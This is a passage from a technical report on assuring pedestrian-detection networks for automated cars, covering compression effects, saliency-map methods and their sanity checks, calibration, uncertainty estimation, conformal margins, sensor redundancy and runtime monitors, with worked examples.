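Hooker and colleagues found that pruning made networks more sensitive to corrupted images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 40% lower than the unpruned network's under one type of noise, but only 8% lower when brightness changed. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) reports that pruning instead improved robustness, calibration and accuracy. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, also found compression settings that preserved or improved robustness.

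The difference is probably due in part to how much spare capacity the networks had. Da Silva and colleagues used CIFAR, a collection of tiny pictures in 10 or 100 classes. Hooker and colleagues found that even 90% pruning significantly affected only two classes in the ten-class version. Another difference is that Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks during training, whereas the networks in the 2024 study were pruned afterwards.

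Relative scores such as rPC can also be misleading here. Under blur, the medium YOLO12 detector lost a smaller share of its clean score at 8 bits (11.0%) than at 32 bits (12.3%), but its average precision was lower at 8 bits (43.2% compared with 45.8%). *CrowdCC* (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting networks and measured the response to corruption separately from the loss on clean images. By that measure, 8-bit quantisation changed the average response only slightly for most corruptions.

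Storing weights in 4 bits leaves less margin for error. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) did this with image classifiers. One network lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images but 5.6 under a severe change of contrast. A small trained addition to the last layer recovered 2.7 of those 5.6 points. Another network, ResNet-50, lost almost nothing under noise, but its file shrank by only 7%, so most of its weights apparently stayed at full precision. Detectors, which also have to place boxes, may respond differently.

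### Compressing and robust training together

Varghese and colleagues, working in the KI Absicherung project, tested whether the order of robust training and compression matters. They trained a Cityscapes segmentation network on altered images and measured its mean IoU under noise and blur. For the compressed versions, they pruned 30% of the weights and quantised the network to 8 bits.

| Procedure | Clean images | Corrupted images | Size |
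|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no compression | 69.8% | 44.0% | 237 MB |
| Robust training, no compression | 70.0% | 53.7% | 237 MB |
| Ordinary training, then compression | 62.6% | 35.8% | 52 MB |
| Robust training, then compression | 64.3% | 37.1% | 52 MB |
| Pruning, robust training, then quantisation | 64.8% | 43.4% | 52 MB |
| Everything together | 68.1% | 52.5% | 52 MB |

Compressing the robust network removed nearly all of its advantage. The retraining after pruning used only ordinary images, which probably explains much of the loss. A team that prunes a robust detector should therefore keep the altered images in the retraining.

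The joint method also used quantisation-aware training, while the other compressed versions used post-training quantisation. In the separate comparison, quantisation-aware training scored about 3 points higher, so it explains only part of the joint method's 9-point lead over the next-best compressed version. Differences of 2 points may be due to chance, since the network with ordinary training scored higher with 50% of its weights pruned than with 30%.

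### Attacks and confidence

Evidence on how quantisation affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks is also mixed. Varghese and colleagues cite a study in which fewer bits made networks harder to attack, while Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues cite work in which quantisation made them more vulnerable. Rounding can remove the gradients used to compute an attack, so an evaluation should also compute attacks on the unrounded original and test them on the compressed network. *Adversarial Robust Model Compression Using In-Train Pruning* (Vemparala, Singh and colleagues, 2021) combines adversarial training and pruning in one training objective to build in robustness.

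Compression can shift confidences even when the boxes stay the same. If the example detector reports people at a confidence of 0.5 or more, and quantisation lowers all confidences by 0.03, it no longer reports people whose original confidence was between 0.50 and 0.53. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* notes that earlier work had not examined whether a distilled network's calibration survives 8-bit quantisation.

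### From the trained network to the car

The team should set the latency budget before compressing the network, and measure latency on the car's own computer while its other programs are running. It can then apply the mildest compression that meets the budget, since each further step casts doubt on more of the evidence gathered before compression.

Developers should compare the original and compressed detectors image by image. Suppose the original misses 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrians and the compressed detector misses 1,040 of the same 10,000. If the detectors had been tested on different pedestrians, a difference of 40 could easily be due to chance. But if the compressed detector misses 150 people that the original found and finds 110 that the original missed, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. People should review all 150 new misses, especially those close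 to the car, and check whether the missed pedestrians have something in common, such as wheelchairs or dark clothing.

The team then uses the development set to recalibrate the confidences and choose the reporting threshold again. This report covers measures of calibration with the other uncertainty methods.

The final tests have to use the compiled network on the target hardware. A compiler merges layers and selects arithmetic for a particular chip, which can change the output even without further compression. In the warehouse study, differences between two software toolchains changed the accuracy of even the baseline networks. If the team changes the compiler or the chip, it should repeat the image-by-image comparison before relying on the old test results.

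## Explaining what the network responds to

If the example detector draws a correct box around a woman on a zebra crossing, an assessor may still ask whether it responded to the woman or to the white stripes under her feet. If most nearby pedestrians in the training images were on crossings, the network could have learned to rely on the stripes. It would then do worse at detecting people who cross elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did, and a test set with the same bias would not reveal the problem.

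Engineers can trace the output back to individual pixels, examine the network's inner layers, or approximate the network with a simpler model. They can also design the detector so that people can more easily follow how it produces its output.

### Pixel attribution

A pixel attribution method assigns each pixel a share of one number the network computes. For a detector, the engineer must first choose that number, such as the confidence of a box or the position of its left edge. Software then displays the shares as a heatmap over the image.

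The simplest method uses the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the score f would change if pixel xᵢ changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one input why this can mislead:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which makes x look irrelevant, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The same can happen when a detector's score for a pedestrian is so high that small changes to the image no longer affect it.

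Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the real image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The integral is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output. For a whole image, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so engineers can check the computation. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

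The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ can make attributions misleading at night. With a black baseline, a black coat gets almost no attribution, however much it affected the network's output. If coat pixels have a value of 0.02 and pixels in the stripes of a pedestrian crossing have a value of 0.9, and their average gradients are equal, each stripe pixel gets 45 times as much attribution as each coat pixel. The map would then wrongly indicate that the detector used the crossing. Repeating the computation with a white baseline can expose this error.

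Two reasonable methods can also disagree. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two signals, a head signal of 1 and a leg signal of 3, and both are 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the head. The Shapley value, which averages each signal's contribution over every order in which the signals could be added, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

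Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a set of coarse feature maps Aᵏ. It weights each map by the average gradient of the score y with respect to that map and keeps the positive part of the sum:

wₖ = mean of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all positions

heatmap = max(0, Σ wₖAᵏ).

An adult 40 m away appears 43 pixels high, which is little more than the height of one cell if each cell of these maps covers 32 × 32 pixels. The same cell may also contain part of the crossing, so the assessor cannot use Grad-CAM to answer their question at that distance.

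Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. In the basic version, each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the value of input i and wᵢⱼ its weight. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1, its inputs get 0.6 and 0.3. LRP needs only one backward pass. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs can get different LRP maps. When a compiler merges two layers for the car's chip, the map may therefore change even if every detection stays the same.

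Occlusion methods cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes, so they do not need access to the network's weights. If covering the crossing lowers the confidence of the woman's box from 0.92 to 0.88, and covering the woman lowers it to 0.10, the detector relied mainly on her part of the image.

D-RISE, an occlusion method for object detectors, runs the detector on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image. In each copy, it finds the box that best matches the original in position and class, and weights the mask by the quality of the match. It then adds up the weighted masks to make a map, in which pixels get high values if they tended to be visible when the detector still found the object. To investigate why the detector missed a pedestrian, an engineer can start from the pedestrian's labelled box instead. With 5,000 masks and 30 ms per run, one map takes two and a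 half minutes. Houben and colleagues describe perturbation methods as much easier to interpret than gradients, but say that the computing time and the restriction to single images prevent widespread use.

### Testing the maps

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This erases what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change clearly.

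Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map throughout, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes guided backpropagation as close to an edge detector, which can outline a pedestrian in any image without using a network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, because the method multiplies by the input image. But the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive stopped correlating with the original ranking almost at once. An engineer who judges the map by eye would miss this change. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a proof that one common form of LRP equals the gradient times the input in certain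 simple networks, so LRP can have the same problem.

A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The maps from integrated gradients still showed the shape of the object, so an analyst could have mistaken them for valid explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images used. The researchers used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew which object the map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. The original test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable.

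Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the randomisation test on object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, using 15 everyday photographs. They scored each combination of detector and method on six visual criteria, such as whether the map from the random network still looked like an edge drawing, with a best possible score of 7. The "smoothed" versions average the maps from several noisy copies of the image.

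| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Smoothed | Integrated gradients | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The study concludes that the detector matters more than the attribution method. This holds for the first two detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the method made a large difference. EfficientDet-D0 also had an advantage because it lacks the type of neuron at which guided backpropagation discards gradients. On this detector, the method therefore works like a plain gradient. The ranking is tentative because the study used only 15 images and based its scores on visual judgement. Sensitivity also varied between classes, so a successful test on cars is weak evidence about maps for pedestrians.

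Deletion and insertion scores measure whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. For deletion, software removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and plots the network's confidence against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose the example detector's confidence in a pedestrian starts at 0.9 and software removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map the confidence falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, an area of 0.21. With another it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, an area of 0.51, so the first map identified the influential pixels better. Insertion starts with a blurred or empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

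Sundararajan and colleagues object that the network's confidence may fall merely because it has never seen images with holes in them. Confidence may also stay high after a person is covered, because a grey patch in the shape of a person still has a person's outline. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found scores of this kind unreliable. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside the labelled box, but it counts all use of context as an error. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the map for a cabbage butterfly also highlights the leaf it sits on, and the network may in fact have used the leaf.

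### Reading concepts from inner layers

A heatmap shows which parts of the input influenced the network's output, but not what the network detected there. Concept analysis tests whether a layer contains information about a named concept, such as "head" or "leg".

The team outlines heads in a set of images, runs the detector and records the values a(p) at every position p of one layer. It then trains a small linear classifier on these values:

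head(p) = σ(w · a(p) + b),

where σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The vector w is the direction in the layer that corresponds to "head". On new images, the team compares the predicted head areas with the outlined ones by IoU. An IoU of 0.6 would be good evidence that the layer represents heads, provided that a classifier trained on randomly placed outlines scores far lower.

The classifier can read information that the detector might not use. To test this, the team moves the layer's values slightly in the direction w and checks whether the pedestrian score rises. If it rises in nearly all images for "head" and hardly ever for random directions, heads probably contribute to the detection. The team can repeat the test with "zebra crossing" to look for the shortcut that worried the assessor.

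Schwalbe describes how to combine concepts with rules. One rule states that a head belongs to a person: wherever the layer indicates a head, the output should indicate a person. Since both values lie between 0 and 1, software needs a graded version of "if … then", such as

truth = min(1, 1 − head(p) + person(p)).

If the head value is 0.9 and the person value is 0.2, the rule that a head implies a person has a truth value of only 0.3, and someone should look at the image. This check doesn't require labels on the new images, so the team can use it to search recordings for missed pedestrians.

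The check fails if the layer misses the head as well. If a dark scene lowers both values to 0.1, the truth value is 1 and the check does not detect the miss. The check also raises false alarms for shop dummies and people on posters.

### Interpretable proxies

A proxy is a simpler model that imitates the network, such as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a linear formula. LIME, a widely used method, divides one image into patches, hides random combinations of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear formula that gives each patch a weight, for example +0.6 for the torso and +0.1 for the crossing. The formula applies only to that image and close variations of it.

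Rules can express relations that a heatmap cannot. Houben and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a sleeping person because the eyes are closed. A heatmap can mark the eyes but cannot show that being closed is what matters about them, which a rule can state.

Houben and colleagues judge proxies by their accuracy on new examples, their fidelity to the network, their consistency between training runs and how easily people can understand them. These goals conflict, because a set of rules short enough to read will usually miss part of what the network does. No general method guarantees fidelity, and a proxy with high average fidelity can still be useless. If the example detector finds 90% of pedestrians, a proxy with the single rule "the detector finds every pedestrian" agrees with it 90% of the time but is wrong about every miss, and the assessor needs to understand the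 misses. The team should therefore report a proxy's fidelity separately for missed pedestrians.

### Detectors built to be interpretable

*Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Oldenburg, builds the explanation into the detector. The first design learns four prototypes, typical patterns of the network's internal values, and reports a pedestrian where the image's values are close to them in squared distance. Training does not specify what the prototypes should represent, and when Feifel looked at the pedestrians closest to each prototype, their individual characteristics were hard to tell apart.

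The second design therefore uses named concepts. Training pulls the inner values for heads, torsos, arms and legs towards a separate vector for each part and pushes background values away. The network marks body parts by how close their inner values are to these vectors, and simple rules combine the marked parts with the predicted boxes.

Feifel measured the log-average miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians in two distance ranges. The false alarms in this version of the measure are "ghosts", boxes with no clear relation to any real person.

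| Interpretable design | Trained on | Tested on | Up to 24 m: ordinary / interpretable | 24–48 m: ordinary / interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Real images | Real images | 1.16% / 0.16% | 3.07% / 3.66% |
| Body parts, MDLA backbone | Synthetic images | Synthetic images | 2.71% / 2.44% | 1.95% / 1.69% |
| Body parts, HRNet backbone | Synthetic images | Synthetic images | 3.24% / 3.38% | 1.79% / 1.92% |
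| Body parts | Synthetic images | Real images | 11.74% / 9.98% | 19.73% / 17.53% |

With HRNet, a larger backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), the body-part detector was slightly worse in both ranges, although the thesis presents it as better on all measures. The results contradict the old assumption that an interpretable network must be much less accurate, but they do not show that interpretability reliably improves detection. The prototype detector's gain at close range is also smaller than the change Feifel got by retraining the ordinary detector and choosing among its saved versions with the new measure, which lowered its miss rate from 2.61% to 1.16%.

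The second range matters more for the example detector because it has to find people between 40 and 19 m away, and most of that stretch lies beyond 24 m, where the prototype detector did worse than the ordinary one. The number of false alarms also affects the comparison. At one false alarm of any kind per image, the body-part detector with MDLA missed 1.38% of clearly visible people between 24 and 48 m, compared with 0.90% for the ordinary one.

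The body-part detector's advantage was clearest when Feifel trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones. It had lower miss rates and outlined body parts much better, with a mean IoU at close range of 60% compared with 48%. Further training on unlabelled real images reduced its miss rate to 3.09% at close range and 9.27% at longer range. An ordinary detector trained on labelled real images still had far lower miss rates, at 0.24% and 3.58%.

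Feifel also measured how well the inner values separate the body parts from each other and from the background. The silhouette coefficient, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups, rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Another standard index, where lower is better, hardly changed (1.61 and 1.60). In a statistical test, correctly recognised body parts were significantly closer to their concept vectors than background was. But this test is nearly circular, because the network recognises a body part by its closeness to the vector, and the sample leaves out body parts that the network overlooked.

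The explanation also covers only part of the decision. The network predicts a pedestrian's box separately from the body parts it finds, and the rules then check the box against those parts. This check can identify a box with no visible body part in it, but it does not explain why the network placed the box there.

### Explanations as evidence

The best argument for attribution is that it has exposed shortcuts that test scores did not reveal. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard benchmark. Heatmaps made with LRP highlighted a corner of the image, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. To confirm that the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited the images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier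 labelled the picture as a horse. They called such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The classifier was an older type of model, not a deep network, but a deep network can learn to rely on a tag in the same way.

Feifel argues more broadly that a team can measure the inner structure of an ordinary detector but can only guess why that structure arose. In the body-part detector, the team specifies the structure in advance, builds it in through the training loss and then tests for it. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, similarly requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. An assessor could at least check that the detector has a part responsible for recognising legs.

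The main objection is that a plausible explanation of one detection doesn't show what the next one will depend on. Suppose the team inspects heatmaps for 300 randomly chosen detections, and all of them highlight the person. Even if every map is right, up to 1% of detections could still depend on something else, by the same 3/n rule that applies to test encounters, whereas the example detector may fail in only 1 of 10,000 encounters. The sample also leaves out the people the detector misses, who are the ones in danger.

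According to Schwalbe, a method's results count as evidence only if the method measures what the claim needs, is known to work and is applied correctly. Attribution methods are often not known to work, because there is no agreed correct heatmap to compare their output with. A team can partly make up for this by testing the method on a detector with a known shortcut. It trains a copy of the example detector on images in which people appear only on zebra crossings, confirms that the copy misses people elsewhere, and then makes heatmaps for the copy. If these highlight the stripes in only 20 of 50 images, a heatmap for the real detector that doesn't highlight them is weak evidence that it has no such shortcut.

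Explanations work better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a heatmap highlights the crossing under a pedestrian, the detector may be relying on crossings to detect people. The team can test this, for example by rendering the same 1,000 people once on a crossing and once on plain asphalt. If the detector misses 80 on the crossing and 140 on the asphalt, the team has measured the shortcut's effect in those scenes and can include the result in the safety argument, whether or not the heatmap was accurate.

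## Uncertainty estimates, redundancy and runtime monitors

Even after careful testing, the example detector will make mistakes on the road, so the car needs signs that an output may be wrong. One sign is the confidence the detector attaches to each box. Others come from additional networks, other sensors and earlier images. A runtime monitor checks these signals while the car drives and triggers a safer response, such as slowing down, when an output may be wrong.

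### Why a confidence of 0.95 is not a 95% chance

The detector computes a raw score z for each box and converts it into a confidence with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This confidence need not match how often such boxes are correct, and training tends to push it too high. Once the network detects a pedestrian in a training image, raising the score from 3 to 6 still cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. The confidence then rises from 0.95 to 0.998, even if the network does no better on new images.

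The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Software sorts the detections into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share that is right in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of detections:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share right_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose 600 detections have a confidence of 0.95 and 510 of them (85%) are right, while 400 have a confidence of 0.60 and 220 of them (55%) are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

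Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every raw score by one number T, which the team fits on labelled images outside the training set. With T = 1.7, the confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.85 and the 0.60 becomes 0.56, so the error drops to about 0.004. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the ranking of the predictions stays the same. A raw score of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5 at any temperature, so a detector with its reporting threshold at 0.5 still reports the same boxes. The tracker and the braking software benefit because they receive a more accurate confidence for each box.

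Two more flexible corrections are Platt scaling, which multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old confidences to new ones. Penquitt and colleagues applied both to six detectors on Cityscapes. For Faster R-CNN, isotonic regression cut the error from 8.5% to about 0.001%. In a new sample of 10,000 boxes, chance alone would usually leave an error of 0.5–1%, so they may have fitted and measured the correction on the same boxes, which a team should avoid.

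### Calibration for boxes

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) defines calibration for detectors by precision, because a pedestrian the detector misses has no box and so no confidence score to check. Under this definition, 90 of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 should match a real object. A detector can meet it perfectly and still miss half the people in the street. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites work by Kuzucu and colleagues that lists the failure to account for missed objects among the structural flaws of the usual evaluation.

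The detection ECE of Küppers and colleagues can also group boxes by position and size, so that overconfidence in one group no longer cancels out underconfidence in another. This changed the results considerably on everyday photographs. For the SSD detector, with boxes grouped by confidence, width and height, the error was 11.4%. A standard correction based on confidence alone lowered it only to 10.7%, while one that also used box size lowered it to 4.7%. For the example detector, a confidence that is right on average could be too high for small boxes, which include most distant children. Küppers and colleagues also found larger errors near the edges of the image, where people stepping off the pavement appear.

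The finer measure needs far more data. Dividing confidence, two coordinates, width and height into five bins each gives 3,125 bins in total, and many will hold too few boxes to estimate precision reliably.

### Estimating uncertainty

A single confidence score combines two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from the data. A blurred figure 60 m away may be a person or a post, and further training won't settle which. The other comes from the model, for example because its training data included hardly any wheelchair users, and more images of them would reduce it.

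A deep ensemble estimates model uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting weights and comparing their answers. If five networks assign confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to a figure in the scene, the average is 0.58. Five answers of 0.58 would have the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether the networks disagree.

Monte Carlo dropout runs an image through one network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time so that the answers vary. Houben and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the computing effort by 20 to 100, or by 2 to 10 if only the last layer varies. They also warn that it can still give confident false predictions and that its answers are less diverse than an ensemble's. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites a steering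 network that needed 128 passes. At 25 ms per pass, that would take 3.2 s, during which the example car travels 44 m.

Bayesian neural networks put both methods on a common theoretical footing. They replace each fixed set of weights W with a probability distribution based on the training data D,

p(W | D) = p(D | W) · p(W) / p(D),

and average the output over all plausible weights. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Approximations treat the weights as independent of each other or consider only weights close to one trained solution.

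Single-pass methods avoid the repetition. One adds an output σ that states how far the predicted position x̂ may be from the true position x, and trains it with the loss

(x − x̂)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

If the predicted position is off by 2 m, the loss is 7.3 when the predicted standard deviation σ is 0.5 m and 1.2 when it is 2 m, so training favours a σ that matches the actual error. However, the network learns σ from its training images and may predict a small σ for an object unlike any in those images.

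### Cost, fog and a new city

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović et al., 2026) compares several methods on Cityscapes and on the same streets in artificial fog with 150 m visibility, the limit of the example car's ODD. Its own method makes five sets of predictions in one pass, each from a different group of learned starting points. Software then merges overlapping boxes and lowers the confidence if only some groups found the object.

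| Method | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog | Decoder time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 11.8% | 17.1% | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.9% | 14.6% | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Deep ensemble of five | 9.8% | 12.1% | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| GroupEnsemble | 10.4% | 14.4% | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 10.4% | 14.0% | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

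The ensemble was the best calibrated, but it takes longer than the 30 ms that the example detector has per image. The times cover only the decoder, the last part of the network, on a workstation graphics card. The five ensemble members share one encoder, and five complete networks would need even more computing time.

On nuScenes, an ensemble of six networks did worse than a single uncorrected detector. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 9.1% for the ensemble and 8.6% for the single detector. Mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2%. The paper explains that software has to match the boxes from different networks, and in crowded scenes it merged boxes that belonged to neighbouring objects. People walking close together could cause the same problem.

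A correction fitted after training adds almost no computation while driving, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that temperature scaling and related methods assume data from the same distribution. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this with a camera-based detector by fitting the corrections on clean images and applying them to corrupted ones. In a separate experiment, they trained and corrected the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

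| Correction, fitted per class | Clean | Corrupted | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Platt scaling | 4.0% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic regression with feature density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Corruption cancels most of the benefit. With isotonic regression, the error on corrupted images is almost as high as the uncorrected error on clean ones. The method in the last row also estimates how closely each detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. This estimate helped in Singapore but hardly at all under corruption. Computing it takes 9 ms on a data-centre graphics card, nearly a third of the example detector's time budget. A simpler density model takes 0.6 ms but almost eliminates the advantage under corruption.

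Segmentation shows a similar decline. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), the uncorrected error on Cityscapes rose from 7.0% under mild corruption to 15.3% under strong corruption.

Temperature scaling can also make networks more confident in their wrong answers. This happened when *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and used them on another, because temperatures below 1 push confidences towards 0 and 1. The ordinary detector in the study by Yang and colleagues was underconfident on clear days, so temperature scaling would raise its confidences. A team with such a detector should check how scaling changes the confidence of false boxes in fog before using it.

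### False boxes and empty road

A meta-classifier is a small model that predicts whether a detected bounding box is false. Its inputs can include the box's confidence, size and shape, and how much repeated predictions vary. Houben and colleagues describe another input, the size of the weight change that training would make if the prediction were treated as correct. A wrong prediction should conflict more with what the network has learned and so require a larger change. They report that the geometry of a predicted region helps a lot in finding segmentation errors on familiar data, but that its value for unfamiliar objects was still an open question.

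Using a meta-classifier to delete boxes is risky because it can delete correct detections. Suppose the example detector finds 9,000 of 10,000 pedestrians and reports 1,000 false ones. If the meta-classifier deletes 800 false boxes and 90 correct ones, the car brakes needlessly far less often, but the miss rate rises from 10% to 10.9%.

A meta-classifier for boxes also cannot find a pedestrian for whom the detector predicted no box. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) points out that ordinary detectors give no probability that an area without boxes is free. Multiplying the "road" probabilities of the pixels in a segmentation also gives a poor estimate, because it wrongly treats neighbouring pixels as independent. With a probability of 0.999 for each of 1,000 pixels, a clear patch of road gets a probability of only 37%.

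Their network instead predicts a density of object centres λ across the image. The probability that a region A contains none is

P(A is free) = exp(−∫_A λ).

If the network predicts 0.05 centres in a region, the region has a 95% probability of being free. On random Cityscapes patches of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was 0.3%, compared with 22.5% for segmentation with the same basic design. The error was 8.4% for whether any part of a person is in the patch, which matters more for braking. A low error also doesn't prove that the network can locate people, since giving every patch the average probability would produce an error of zero. The method processed 16 images a second, compared with 20 for the example detector, and its detection accuracy was about 10 points below that of Faster R-CNN.

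### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to each box so that the enlarged box contains the whole person with a chosen probability. For the example detector and a target of 95%, it works like this:

1. The team collects 999 detected pedestrians with correct labels from outside the training data.
2. For each one, software measures how many pixels the true box extends beyond the predicted box on its worst side.
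3. It sorts these 999 numbers and takes the one at position (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. Suppose this is 6 pixels.
4. On the road, the car enlarges every box by 6 pixels on each side.

The car uses the lower edge of the bounding box to estimate how far away the person is. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.3 m above a flat road, lowering that edge by a margin of 6 pixels reduces the estimate from 40 m to a more cautious 34 m.

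The enlarged box is guaranteed to contain a new detected pedestrian with a probability of at least 95%, whatever network produced the box. This guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the 999 pedestrians and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. It also holds only on average. If one pedestrian in ten appears at night, coverage of 97% by day and 77% at night still averages 95%. The team can compute a separate margin for night if it has enough pedestrian examples from night.

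Driving data fit the assumption of exchangeability poorly. Successive images show the same person, so 999 bounding boxes may come from only 60 people. The car also later encounters weather, streets and kinds of road user that the labelled sample does not represent.

Enlarging boxes does not help with missed pedestrians, because they have no box. The team can use the same procedure to choose a confidence threshold that limits misses, but if the detector produces no candidate box for 3% of pedestrians, it will miss them even at a threshold of zero.

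### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each fail in 1 of 100 encounters, and the car brakes if either reports a person. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 1 of 10,000 encounters, which is exactly the example car's limit. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, that disables both. The chance that both fail becomes

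0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 925, nearly 11 times the limit. A third channel with the same shared cause improves this only to about 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared causes would help much more than adding channels.

The rule for combining the channels also matters. If the car brakes on a report from either channel, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, most false alarms disappear, but the car would fail in about 1 of 53 encounters. Braking when at least two of three channels agree keeps both false alarms and misses fairly low, although with these figures the car would still fail in about 1 of 800 encounters.

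Several networks using the same camera share the most causes of failure, including the lens, the light and usually the training data. Different designs and separate datasets reduce the overlap. Houben and colleagues warn that comparing networks reveals where they disagree but not the weaknesses they share. Different sensors share fewer causes of failure, but the software that processes their data can waste this advantage, as in the Uber crash, where radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before impact.

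Successive images provide a form of redundancy that needs fewer resources. Software can estimate how each part of the picture moves, shift the previous detections accordingly and compare them with the new ones. This can make up for brief lapses in detection, but it doesn't help with a person whom the detector has missed from the start.

### A monitor for the example detector

Mohseni and colleagues classify runtime monitors as a "safe fail" strategy, which keeps the vehicle in a safe state when a component fails. In conventional software, a monitor uses fixed rules to detect crashes or hardware faults. Predicting a network's errors is harder, because the network can be wrong with high confidence.

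Suppose the team adds a lidar to the example car. The monitor raises an alarm if the lidar measures a solid object in the car's path over several scans but the detector outputs no box there. The monitor doesn't need to recognise the object, so it depends less on the training data than a second pedestrian detector would.

In the earlier example of misses that come together, the detector failed in 1 of 500 encounters. To reach 1 in 10,000, the monitor has to catch 95% of these failures, and in time for the car to stop. The team sets the threshold by testing several values, here with illustrative results:

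| Alarm threshold | Failures caught | Remaining failures | False alarms per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 |
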